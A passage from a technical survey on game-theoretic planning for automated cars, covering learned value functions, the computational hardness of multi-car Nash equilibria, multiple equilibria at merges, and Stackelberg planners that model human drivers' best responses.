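Chiu and colleagues' own proposal is modelled on defensive driving. The ego vehicle assumes that other drivers are distracted and behave as adversaries for the first part of the horizon, then return to ordinary costs that include avoiding a crash. In one simulation with a 15 s horizon, the ego vehicle plans for an oncoming car that swerves into its lane and then goes back. A longer adversarial phase makes the plan more defensive, and they suggest using the longest phase that still keeps the plan close to the one for normal traffic. The method loses the safety guarantee because the other driver may stay adversarial for longer than the designer chose. The game is also general-sum again, which brings back the coupled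 equations.

### Learning the value functions

Since a grid cannot hold the value functions of two realistic cars, several groups now train neural networks to approximate them. The network takes a state and a time as input and returns a value. Training needs no grid, because the algorithm picks states and times at random. It measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and the condition at time T, then adjusts the network to reduce the error. Networks trained this way are called physics-informed neural networks.

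In the zero-sum case, such a network can be checked against a reference solution. Li and colleagues trained one on a chase between two cars, each with a position and a heading, for six state variables in total. The pursuer moves at constant speed, and the evader slows down when it turns sharply. The network's reachable tube closely matched a grid solution and was slightly conservative. The grid solution was possible only because the problem shrinks to three variables when one car's position and heading are measured relative to the other's. The network was trained on all six variables without any information about this symmetry. Slowing in turns also let the evader escape from some positions where a constant-speed car would have been caught.

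No reference solution exists for larger pursuit games, with 10 and 50 state variables, so Li and colleagues simulated them from 2,048 random starting states. Of the starts the network classed as safe, 99.1% proved safe in simulation with 10 variables and 96.4% with 50. These games consist of separate pursuer–evader pairs that do not affect one another's motion, which makes them easier than traffic with the same number of variables.

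The general-sum game between two ordinary drivers is harder to learn, mainly because of collisions. A crash is unavoidable from some states, and a tiny change in position can separate such a state from a harmless one, so the value function jumps. A network trained at random points tends to smooth over the jump, which blurs the boundary a driver most needs to know. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) examined three remedies: adding solved equilibria to the training data, making the collision penalty steeper in stages, and adding a dimension to the state so that the value becomes continuous. Its sequel, *Pontryagin Neural Operator for Solving Parametric General-Sum Differential Games* (2024), tested a single network on a two-car game at an uncontrolled intersection and found that it came close to the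 true solutions in safety across a range of collision-zone sizes.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues moved to cars that steer. Their two driving cases, an encounter on a narrow road and a double lane change, each have nine dimensions, with four state variables per car plus time. A parameter for each driver sets how much room the pair needs, from 1.5 m to 2.5 m on the narrow road, so one network covers many combinations of drivers. Generating 1,000 training trajectories from Pontryagin's conditions took 333 minutes, or about 20 seconds each, and training on the narrow-road case took another 1,094 minutes. A comparison network trained on 2,000 solved trajectories, without the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, took almost the same total time of about 24 hours.

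In tests from 600 starting states where the exact solution avoids a crash, the network that combined examples with the equation collided less often than the competing method, including for drivers it had not been trained on. It still collided in some runs, so it only approximates a safe solution and does not guarantee safety. Its examples come from the boundary value solver, so that solver's trouble with multiple equilibria affects it too. After the day of computing, the trained network returns a control almost at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, existing game solvers produce at most 60 solutions a second, while safety-critical settings need around 500.

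Adams and colleagues address the missing guarantee by training the networks and then using verification software to bound the remaining mismatch over the whole region of states, including those that training never sampled. For a two-player zero-sum game, the error in the value is at most the horizon times the largest mismatch in the equation, plus the largest mismatch at the final time, apart from a small term from the smoothing used in training. In a 10 s chase, the two bounds were about 0.023 and 0.43, so the value is wrong by no more than about 0.66, in units of squared distance. A similar calculation shows that neither player could gain more than about 1.3 by switching to any other strategy. The chase has an exact solution, and the learned values were close to it. However, its players can change direction instantly, unlike cars, and the bound on the value holds only for zero-sum games.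 With general-sum costs, the method can still limit what a player would gain by deviating, but Adams and colleagues warn that a tight limit over the full range of states is harder to obtain.

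## Why a third car makes the equilibrium so much harder to find

Almost every method in the previous section handles only two cars, and surveys often treat that as the limit of the theory. Di and Shi write that the classical differential game "becomes intractable for an equilibrium of more than two players", but give no proof or citation. They also call the two-car equilibrium challenging to solve, and most of the two-car studies they review replace it with something simpler. They attribute the scarcity of game-based work on one automated car among several human drivers partly to the high dimension of the coupled system.

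The word "intractable" covers several obstacles here. The joint state grows with every car, and so does the number of orders in which the cars could pass. The drivers' value functions depend on one another, and the equations that link them can be unstable. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also hard in the complexity-theoretic sense. Some of these obstacles are already present with two cars, and one large class of games avoids most of them with any number of cars.

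### The size of the grid

The growth is easiest to see in the grid method of the previous section. Suppose four numbers describe a car (two for position, one for heading, one for speed) and each gets 20 grid points. The grid then has 20⁴ = 160,000 points for one car, 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for two and 4.1 × 10¹⁵ for three.

At eight bytes per value, the two value functions of the two-car game fill about 400 gigabytes for a single time step. The three value functions of the three-car game fill nearly 100 million gigabytes. Even that grid is too coarse to be useful, because 20 points over 100 m of road are more than 5 m apart, too far to distinguish a near miss from a crash. On a long straight road only relative positions matter, which removes one state variable and reduces storage by a single factor of 20, however many cars there are.

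Adding the third car multiplies the size of the grid by 160,000, just as adding the second did. The growth depends on the number of state variables, regardless of who controls them. A single planner controlling all three cars would have one value function instead of three but would need the same grid. Chiu and colleagues use a more detailed model with six state variables per car, so two of their cars have as many state variables as three of the simpler ones. Neural networks avoid the grid but introduce the errors near collisions described in the previous section.

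Open-loop plans avoid it too. With a 5 s horizon, steps of 0.1 s and two controls per car, a third car raises the number of control values to be chosen from 200 to 300. The number of equations in Pontryagin's conditions grows faster, because each driver's costate also covers the other cars' state variables. With four state variables per car, N cars produce 4N(N + 1) differential equations, which is 24 for two cars and 48 for three. A computer can easily handle this quadratic growth.

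### Value functions that depend on one another

A two-player zero-sum game has only one Hamilton–Jacobi equation to solve. The theory of viscosity solutions shows that, under broad conditions, this equation has a unique solution, which changes only slightly when the costs change slightly.

This shortcut works only for zero-sum games with two players. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern observed in the 1940s that adding one player turns any game into a zero-sum game, as Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) note in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. In the merge, the extra player could be a bystander who does nothing and whose cost is −(JA + JB). At the one-shot equilibrium the drivers' costs are 13.5 and 37.5, so the bystander's is −51 and the three sum to zero. The drivers' problem is unchanged, so a three-player zero-sum game can be as hard to solve as a two-player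 general-sum one.

Bressan and Priuli note in *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* that no general theorems are known on the existence or uniqueness of solutions to the coupled equations of a general-sum game. Bressan and Shen (2004) obtained a stronger negative result in *Semi-cooperative Strategies for Differential Games*, showing that for two players with feedback rules, the system is generically ill-posed. An ill-posed problem has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that can change a lot when the data change slightly.

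The merge shows how the instability arises. Write qA for the slope of VA with respect to the lead x, and qB for the slope of VB. The drivers' best speeds are uA = −qA/4 and uB = qB/4, and the two Hamilton–Jacobi equations become

∂VA/∂t = qA²/8 + qA qB/4

∂VB/∂t = qB²/8 + qA qB/4.

Now add a small ripple along x to the final costs, with a wavelength of L metres, and follow it backwards in time. The linearised equations carry it along at the speeds

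(qA + qB ± √(qA qB)) / 4.

If the slopes have the same sign, these are real numbers, so the ripple travels and stays small. If the slopes have opposite signs, the square root is imaginary and the ripple grows exponentially, at a rate of 2π√|qA qB| / 4L per second.

Near the end of the merge, with a lead of 1 m, the slopes are qA = −6 and qB = 10. They have opposite signs because a longer lead lowers A's cost and raises B's, as it does at that point for every lead between −4 m and 4 m. With these slopes, solving backward through the last tenth of a second magnifies a 1 m ripple about 3.4 times and a 10 cm ripple nearly 200,000 times. The growth rate increases without limit as the ripples get shorter, so an arbitrarily small change in the final costs can produce an arbitrarily large change in the value functions a moment earlier.

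The previous section could still solve this game because the final costs were exact quadratics, which contain no ripples, and the equations turn quadratics into quadratics. Bressan and Shen point out that linear-quadratic games may well be ill-posed problems whose special data always allow a solution. Bressan and Priuli add that the quadratic approach does not show whether the solution would persist under a small non-linear change in the costs.

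When the state is a single number, whether the problem is well-posed depends on the players' goals. It is well-posed if both push the state in the same direction, because the slopes of their value functions then have the same sign. With two or more state numbers, a ripple can run in many directions. For each player, a vector describes how the other's reaction affects that player's future cost. Unless the two vectors are parallel, some direction makes an acute angle with one and an obtuse angle with the other, and ripples in that direction grow. Bressan and Shen prove this for smooth, strictly convex running costs. Two cars on a road have far more than two state numbers between them, so the result already covers ordinary two-car driving games.

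A common way to deal with an unstable equation is to add a little diffusion, which blurs sharp features, and then shrink the diffusion to zero. Bressan and Shen tried this on a one-dimensional example and found periodic wave solutions, but even these are unstable. The smaller the diffusion, the faster both players' controls oscillate. In a merge, two drivers would switch between accelerating and braking more and more rapidly as the diffusion shrinks. Bressan and Shen conclude that, outside a few special cases, the continuous-time feedback Nash equilibrium has "no predictive power".

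Bressan and Shen see two ways to avoid these instabilities. One is to include random disturbances, which stabilise the equations because noise acts like permanent diffusion. The other is to replace the Nash equilibrium with what they call semi-cooperative strategies, in which the players move at each instant to the efficient outcome that improves on the Nash equilibrium by the same amount for both. They prove that the resulting system never shows the worst instabilities, which is necessary for a well-posed problem but does not guarantee one.

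Games with an infinite horizon sometimes have a unique equilibrium. Bressan and Priuli studied two players who control a single number forever, with future costs discounted. When both want to move it in the same direction, an equilibrium exists, and it is unique if the costs are close to linear. When they want to move it in opposite directions, there may be one solution or infinitely many, depending on the costs. Priuli's *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games with Non-Smooth Costs* gives a simple case with infinitely many feedback Nash equilibria, in which one player's cost rises with slope k and the other's falls with slope k. Driving games usually have finite horizons, and *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* describes the stability question for finite-horizon games as largely settled in the negative.

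It is unclear how much this instability matters on the road. Planners work in time steps, and with a fixed step the backward calculation gives a definite answer whenever the small game at each step has one. Human drivers also steer and brake imprecisely, and that noise probably suppresses much of the instability. But there is no reason to expect the answers to converge as the time steps and the grid become finer, because a finer grid allows shorter ripples. The result therefore rules out treating the exact continuous-time feedback equilibrium as something a faster computer would eventually reach.

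### Hardness in the sense of complexity theory

Complexity theorists ask how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. For games, they usually study a finite version in which every player picks from a list of actions and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. Players may randomise their choices. John Nash proved in 1950 that such a game always has at least one equilibrium, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

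In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the payoff table's size. Chen and colleagues proved that without the zero-sum condition, the two-player problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is certain to exist. In the standard example, each point in a finite network has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. Given the start of one line of arrows, the task is to find another point where a line starts or stops. Such a point must exist because the line can't merge with another or loop back on itself. But a short program can describe a network with more points than any computer could visit, and nobody knows a method fundamentally faster than following the line. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast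 algorithm for two-player equilibria would make every PPAD problem quick to solve.

Other researchers had already proved this for four players and then for three. The result showed that two-player games are hard too, although there had been reasons to hope they would be easier, since a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium in rational numbers. Chen and colleagues also showed that allowing an error does not help if the error must shrink as a power of the table size. Adding small random noise to the payoffs does not help either, unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem quickly. The noise result matters for driving because one might otherwise hope that imprecise costs would eliminate the hard cases.

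Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, explain that once a game has a third player, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, which no computer can write out in full. They define a class called FIXP, made up of problems that amount to finding a fixed point (an x with x = F(x)) of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for this class.

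An approximate answer can mean two things here, and with three players they come apart:

- In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. For any number of players, finding one is PPAD-complete when ε has to be small, just as the exact problem is for two.
- A point close to a true equilibrium is much harder to find. With three players, getting even one probability right to within any constant below ½ is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given number. Whether this problem belongs even to NP has been open since the 1970s.

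With two players, a small enough ε guarantees that an ε-equilibrium lies near a true one, and that ε takes only a moderate number of digits to write down. With three, ε may be extremely small while the nearest true equilibrium is still as far away as possible. Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but far from its resting point. For a planner, an ε-equilibrium is usually what matters, because no driver has much reason to depart from it, and finding one is not in a harder complexity class with three players than with two.

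The number of players does matter for rough approximations. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best guarantees for polynomial-time algorithms when payoffs are scaled so that the best and worst are 1 apart: an ε of about 0.31 for two players and ½ for three. A known extension method turns the three-player guarantee into ⅔ for four players and ¾ for five. The bound approaches 1 as players are added, and a bound of 1 is worthless because any set of strategies meets it.

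Deng and colleagues also show that this decline is probably unavoidable. They prove that for every fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ε-equilibrium, assuming that the line-following problem needs nearly exponential time. That number depends on ε, and the theorem does not establish that three players are enough to make the problem this hard. In 2026, preprints from OpenAI and from Anthropic's model Claude reported refutations of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, but Deng and colleagues note that the reported savings in running time do not directly contradict the version they use.

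### Games that unfold over time

A stochastic game is closer to driving than a one-shot game is. It has a finite set of states, and at each step the current state and the players' actions determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Much of the research is on stationary strategies, which depend on the current state but not on the time. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium in stationary strategies that holds from every state is PPAD-complete, so in terms of complexity class it is no harder than finding an approximate equilibrium of a one-shot game.

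Weakening the solution concept to a coarse correlated equilibrium does not remove the difficulty in stochastic games. In such an equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Linear programming finds one quickly in a game played once. But Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary one is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns and a constant error allowed. Their hardness result for the variant that needs to hold only on average over the starting states assumes the PCP for PPAD conjecture. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2026 OpenAI preprint reports a proof of that conjecture. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness to games in which only one player's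 actions affect the next state.

Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, found a sharper difference between two players and three in games of perfect information, where only one player has a choice in each state. With two players, finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and one with rational probabilities always exists. They constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities, and used these games to show that the four-player problem is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem.

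Daskalakis and colleagues point out that when the horizon is finite and strategies may depend on the time, backward induction finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Merges end within seconds, and a driver's rule can and should depend on how much ramp is left. The hardness result for stationary strategies therefore doesn't apply to a planner with a horizon of a few seconds.

### What the theorems mean for smooth driving games

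Suppose each car chooses among 15 actions, which combine five accelerations with three steering angles. At each joint state and time step, two cars then play a game with 225 outcomes, and three cars play one with 3,375. The PPAD results describe how the work grows with the size of such games, but here the size is fixed and small enough for a computer to solve each game approximately by brute force. However, backward induction must solve such a game at every joint state and time step, and a three-car grid has 4.1 × 10¹⁵ joint states. For a few cars with a few actions each, the bottleneck is therefore the dimension of the state, and with that many states even an algorithm that is polynomial in their number is impractical.

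The games in the hardness proofs also don't resemble traffic. Hansen and Nie, for instance, build small groups of states that imitate the gates of a logic circuit, so that an equilibrium of the game gives a solution of the circuit problem. A driver's cost function has only a few weights, for speed, comfort, lane keeping and distance, so it offers little freedom to encode an arbitrary circuit. These theorems don't establish whether games with such costs are hard.

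Smoothness alone doesn't make a game easy to solve, however. In a finite game, the probabilities that players choose are continuous, and expected payoffs are smooth functions of them. Every finite game is thus also a smooth game with continuous controls, so an algorithm that quickly found equilibria in all smooth games would do the same for finite ones. This supports the claim by Chiu and colleagues that computing a global Nash equilibrium is intractable for general dynamics and cost functions. They rightly don't specify a number of players, because even a lone driver with an arbitrary cost function faces a minimisation problem that can have many local minima, and finding the lowest is NP-hard in general.

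Nash's existence theorem also doesn't guarantee the kind of equilibrium planners want. It relies on randomisation, whereas a planner looks for one definite plan per car. When costs are non-convex, as any cost that penalises closeness is, there may be no equilibrium in definite plans, and a solver may fail to converge for that reason.

### Many equilibria, and the need to settle on the same one

The merge had a single equilibrium because the example left out collisions. Suppose the drivers must now end at least 4 m apart, about a car's length. The following two pairs of speeds are then both generalised Nash equilibria.

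| Outcome | uA, uB | Final lead | JA | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | 2, 0 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| B goes first | −1, 5 | −4 | 66 | 50 |

When A goes first, A would like to drive slower, but that would bring the cars too close together. B could get ahead only by adding 8 m/s, which would raise B's cost from 64 to 128. When B goes first, A would have to add 7 m/s to get ahead, which would raise A's cost from 66 to 98. So neither driver wants to leave either equilibrium. The shared constraint also creates a range of equilibria for each order. For example, A can go first at any extra speed from 0 to 6 m/s, provided B is 2 m/s slower.

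The cars can collide if the drivers have different equilibria in mind. If A plays its part in the first (2 m/s) and B plays its part in the second (5 m/s), the final lead is −1 m and they collide. If each defers to the other, A slows by 1 m/s while B holds its speed, so the final lead is 1 m and they also collide. In both cases each driver computed a correct equilibrium, so more computing power wouldn't have helped unless they also agreed on which equilibrium to play.

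N cars can pass a single merge point in N! orders: two for two cars, six for three and 24 for four. Cars already in the same lane can't swap places, which removes some orders. Three cars at an intersection may have three separate crossing points, with up to eight combinations of who goes first at each. If each driver picked an order at random, two drivers would agree half the time, but three choosing among six orders would all agree only one time in 36. Real drivers do much better because speeds, distances and priority rules usually favour one order, but three drivers need these cues more than two do.

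A planner also can't simply compute the best equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis note that finding a specific equilibrium, such as the one with the highest payoff, is NP-hard in finite games. A solver returns whichever equilibrium lies near its starting guess, and another car's solver, or another person, may start from a different guess and reach a different equilibrium.

### Quadratic costs with any number of cars

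If more than two players made a game intractable in itself, linear-quadratic games would be intractable too. They are not, and a third car in the merge shows why. Let car C drive 2 m behind B in the main lane. It wants to be 4 m ahead of B, while B wants to stay 4 m ahead of C and still get ahead of A. With y for B's lead over C, the new leads are x' = 2 + uA − uB and y' = 2 + uB − uC, and the costs are

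JA = (x' − 4)² + 2uA²

JB = (x' + 4)² + (y' − 4)² + 2uB²

JC = (y' + 4)² + 2uC².

Setting each driver's slope to zero gives three linear equations:

3uA − uB = 2

4uB − uA − uC = 8

3uC − uB = 6.

The only solution is uA = 1.73, uB = 3.2 and uC = 3.07 m/s. Each driver's cost is a bowl-shaped curve in their own speed, so this solution is a global equilibrium and the only one. B now responds to both A and C, and speeds up by 0.7 m/s more than it did against A alone. With ten cars, there would be ten equations with ten unknowns.

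The same holds over many time steps. In the backward recursion for feedback rules, the linear system at each step has one row for each control of each car, so three cars that steer and accelerate give six rows. If each of these systems has a unique solution, the recursion gives the equilibrium rule for every state. ILQGames is a solver that applies the recursion repeatedly to approximations of a non-linear game. Chiu and colleagues state that its computation grows with the cube of the number of players and linearly with the horizon.

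The following table compares what a computer has to handle in each method, for cars with four state numbers.

| Cars | Grid points per value function, 20 per state number | Differential equations in Pontryagin's conditions | Coefficients per time step for quadratic value functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 24 | 90 |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 48 | 273 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁵² | 440 | 8,610 |

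Quadratic costs keep the last column small, but a game with such costs has only one equilibrium, so it cannot represent a real merge, which has several equilibria with different passing orders.

An equilibrium can be easier to find for a very large number of cars than for a moderate number. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Autonomous Vehicles Velocity Control* (Huang, Di and colleagues, 2019) lets the number of automated cars in a single lane grow towards infinity, so that each car responds to the density of traffic and not to individual neighbours. The resulting equations give a good approximate equilibrium for the original game when there are many cars. The method relies on the cars being interchangeable, which a handful of drivers at a merge are not.

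### Which equilibria are out of reach

Whether an equilibrium can be computed depends largely on what its strategies can respond to. When a planner checks a proposed three-car solution made of open-loop plans, it can find car A's best reply by holding the other two cars to fixed paths. This is a problem for one car with four state variables, and a grid with 100 points per variable has only 100 million points per time step. The planner can therefore test the solution against large deviations as well as small ones by solving one such problem for each car, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of cars.

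If the strategies are feedback rules, the other cars react to everything A does. A's best reply then depends on all twelve numbers in the state of the three cars, and the check is about as demanding as computing a value function from scratch. A global feedback equilibrium with realistic dynamics is therefore out of reach for three cars, while an open-loop one is not. A grid-based solver can't find a global feedback equilibrium even for two cars, since their eight state numbers exceed the practical limit of about six that Zhang and colleagues report. In continuous time, the equations are also ill-posed, so there may be no stable solution to find.

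Chiu and colleagues computed approximate local feedback equilibria for their traffic simulations in real time. This is consistent with the complexity results, because a local solver does not guarantee that its solution holds up against large deviations, or which passing order it will find. Di and Shi's remark is therefore right about global feedback equilibria with general dynamics, where exact methods already cannot handle two cars. It is wrong about linear-quadratic games of any size, and too pessimistic about open-loop plans and local solutions.

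## Letting one car plan first and the other respond

Two drivers' plans depend on each other, which is easier to handle if only one driver reasons about the other. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner built on this idea. The automated car picks a short plan, assuming that the human driver will take it as given and respond in whatever way suits them best. The car replans at every step.

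The automated car is the leader in a Stackelberg game with open-loop strategies, and the human is the follower. Predict-then-plan reverses these roles, because the car fits its plan around a fixed forecast of the human.

In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) explains that Dragan's group did not model the human as playing the full game because that game is intractable and has many equilibria, and because people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. An earlier model from the group treated the person as a perfect collaborator with the same costs as the robot, so one optimisation produced both plans. In an online study, 234 people solved route-finding puzzles with a robot avatar that used this model. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan as the person moved than when it kept its first plan, so replanning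 partly compensated for the model's simplifications. Drivers don't share a single cost, so for traffic the group gave the person a separate one.

### The nested problem

Let uA now stand for the automated car's whole plan, a list of accelerations and steering inputs for the next N time steps, and uB for the human's. From the present state x0, the planner solves

uB*(uA) = the uB that minimises JB(x0, uA, uB)

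uA* = the uA that minimises JA(x0, uA, uB*(uA)).

The human driver's optimization problem is nested inside the car's. For each plan the car considers, the planner predicts how the human would respond and scores the plan by the outcome. Roboticists call such a system underactuated, meaning that the controller directly commands only part of what moves. Here it controls the car's own wheels and engine, but it can influence the other vehicle only through the human's response.

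Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the full derivation in terms of rewards. In its model, the human predicts the car's next moves from what the car has done so far. Sadigh then assumes that this prediction equals the car's actual plan, arguing that a person can guess the plan well over a short enough horizon.

To improve a trial plan, the planner needs the slope of the car's cost with respect to uA. By the chain rule,

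dJA/duA = ∂JA/∂uA + (∂JA/∂uB)(duB*/duA).

A planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle uses only the first term. The second is the influence term, and it multiplies the effect of the human's actions on the car's cost by the effect of the car's plan on the human's actions. No formula exists for uB*, which is itself the result of an optimisation, but its derivative is available through implicit differentiation. At the human's best response, the slope of the human's cost is zero:

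∂JB/∂uB = 0 at uB = uB*(uA).

This holds for every plan uA, so the left side stays at zero as uA changes. Differentiating it with respect to uA gives

(∂²JB/∂uB²)(duB*/duA) + ∂²JB/∂uB∂uA = 0,

and therefore

duB*/duA = −(∂²JB/∂uB²)⁻¹ (∂²JB/∂uB∂uA).

The inverted matrix describes how sharply the human's cost curves around the best response, and the other matrix describes how a change in the car's plan shifts the human's incentives. With five time steps and two controls, both are 10 by 10. The formula requires solving the human's problem only once and computing some second derivatives, whereas the alternative is to change each of the car's ten control values slightly in turn and solve the human's problem again each time.

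The derivation assumes that the human's cost is smooth, that the human's controls have no binding limits, and that the matrix has an inverse. It also describes only small changes. If the human is indifferent between passing ahead and dropping behind, a tiny change in the car's plan can switch the human's response from one to the other, and the formula does not capture that jump.

### From a trial plan to the first control

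At each time step, the planner goes through the following loop.

1. Take the current state of both cars and a trial plan for the automated one.
2. Find the human's best response to that plan.
3. Compute the slope of the car's cost, including the influence term.
4. Use the slope to improve the plan, and return to step 2 until the plan stops improving.
5. Carry out the first control, discard the rest and start again from the new state.

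Step 4 uses L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the cost's curvature from successive slopes and so converges faster than plain downhill steps. It finds a local minimum, and which one it finds may depend on the trial plan. Sadigh describes the resulting speed as close to real time.

The horizon has to be short, both to keep computation fast and because the human has to be able to guess the plan. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar planner with five steps of 0.1 s, which cover 15 m of road at 30 m/s. The state of each car in Sadigh's simulator is its position, heading and speed. The driver sets steering and acceleration, and a friction term slows the car in proportion to its speed.

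The human's cost comes from recorded driving, through a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the cost function that best explains observed behaviour. Sadigh assumes a weighted sum of five hand-written features: distance to the road boundaries, distance to the middle of the lane, the squared gap between the speed and the speed limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The closeness feature is a bell-shaped bump around the automated car, stretched along the direction in which it is heading. Drivers are not perfectly consistent, so the model makes a trajectory exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

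P(uB | x0, uA) ∝ exp(−JB(x0, uA, uB)).

The learning algorithm picks the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Those trajectories came from a single driver in the simulator, among automated cars that followed fixed routes. During planning, the car applies the same weights to every human it meets.

### Merging ahead, blocking lanes and backing up

A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares two ways of planning a lane change beside a human-driven car. A planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that models the human's best response to its plan merges ahead, a maneuver that relies on the human braking.

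The group also tested whether the car could influence another driver in a chosen way. In the control condition, the car's objective rewarded speed and penalised collisions. The experimental condition added a term that depended on the human's behaviour. Nobody programmed the car with signals or manoeuvres, so anything it did to influence the human came from the optimisation.

Sadigh's user study had ten participants, two women and eight men, each with a licence and at least two years of driving experience. They drove in a simulator with a top-down view, using a steering wheel and pedals. The last column gives the test statistics, which are larger when the two conditions differ more clearly.

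| Scenario | Added to the car's objective | What the car did | Effect on the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, neighbouring lanes | Penalty on the human's squared speed | Merged in front of the human | Drove more slowly: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Highway, car ahead in the human's lane | Reward for the human moving left, or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving the third open | Moved left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) as intended; overall F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
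| Four-way stop | Reward for the human crossing first | Backed up slightly | More often crossed first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The drivers moved in the direction the planner intended in all three scenarios, although their paths did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. This is an encouraging result for a cost function learned from one person. But the two conditions used the same model of the human and differed in the car's objective. The study therefore shows that the car could influence drivers when its objective called for it, but not whether a best response predicts drivers better than some other model would. The many measurements also come from only ten people, in a simulator where a crash has no consequences.

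In all three scenarios, the car uses the human's cost function only to predict the human's actions, so it may influence drivers in ways that go against their interests. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) keeps the best-response model but adds a penalty to the car's objective for inconveniencing the human.

Using one set of weights for all drivers is another weakness, since some drivers never let a car in and others make room. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), by the same four researchers, gives the car a probability for each type of driver, such as attentive or distracted. The distracted type has the same cost function with less weight on avoiding collisions. After each observed response, the car multiplies the probability of each type by how likely that type was to respond that way, then rescales. Its objective adds the expected drop in uncertainty, measured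 as entropy, to a weighted term for its ordinary goals, including safety. This leads the car to probe the other driver by edging towards the neighbouring lane, braking lightly in front of the human or inching into an intersection. An attentive driver reacts, while a distracted one carries on. In the user study, where the experimenters distracted some drivers with mobile phones, the probing car identified the driver's state significantly more accurately than a car that only watched. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, combine the two lines of work and report that probing also made the car more efficient.

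### The merge with A leading

The one-decision merge gives a simple example of the influence term. The costs are JA = (x' − 4)² + 2uA² and JB = (x' + 4)² + 2uB², where x' = 2 + uA − uB is A's final lead. Suppose A is the automated car and plans first. B's cost has ∂²JB/∂uB² = 6 and ∂²JB/∂uB∂uA = −2, so the formula gives duB*/duA = 2/6 = 1/3. B therefore adds a third of a metre per second for each extra metre per second that A adds. B's full response is uB = 2 + uA/3.

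At the Nash equilibrium, with speeds of 1.5 and 2.5 m/s, A's own slope ∂JA/∂uA is zero, so a planner that takes B's speed as fixed has nothing left to improve. But each metre per second that B adds costs A 6 units, which makes the influence term 6 × 1/3 = 2. The total slope is positive, and A can lower its cost by easing off. Substituting B's response into JA gives

JA = (2uA/3 − 4)² + 2uA²,

which is lowest at uA = 12/11. B then chooses 26/11.

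| Who leads | uA, uB | Final lead | JA | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash) | 1.50, 2.50 | 1.00 | 13.50 | 37.50 |
| A | 1.09, 2.36 | 0.73 | 13.09 | 33.52 |
| B | 1.27, 1.82 | 1.45 | 9.72 | 36.36 |

When A leads, A gains about 0.4 and B gains about 4. If B leads, the gains are reversed. Each driver here would rather follow, because the leader gives up some ground to make the race less aggressive, and the follower benefits without giving up any.

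If A is a courteous leader that counts B's cost as heavily as its own, its best choice is to slow down by 0.43 m/s. B then speeds up by 1.86 m/s and ends up just ahead, and the costs are 18.7 for A and 20.7 for B. The total falls from 46.6 to 39.4, but it still exceeds the joint plan's 34.67 because B still minimizes only its own cost.

Whether a leader should ease off or push depends on the follower's cost. Write B's cost as f(x') + 2uB², where f is what A's lead costs B. The formula then gives

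duB*/duA = f″/(f″ + 4).

If f curves upwards, as the quadratic does, each metre B loses adds more to its cost than the last, so B speeds up when A does. If f curves downwards, each lost metre adds less, so B slows down when A speeds up. For example, with f = 8x' − ½x'², B's response is uB = 2 − uA/3. The Nash speeds are 1.2 m/s for A and 1.6 m/s for B. When A leads, it speeds up to 1.41 m/s and B slows to 1.53 m/s, which lowers A's cost from 8.64 to 8.47 and raises B's from 16.64 to 17.97.

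Sadigh's bell-shaped closeness feature curves downwards near its peak, where the cars are almost side by side. There, a human with such a cost tends to yield as the automated car moves ahead, so the planner predicts that the human will brake if the automated car merges in front. If f″ is below −4, B's best response jumps from one side of A to the other instead of changing smoothly.

### A plan the other driver cannot see

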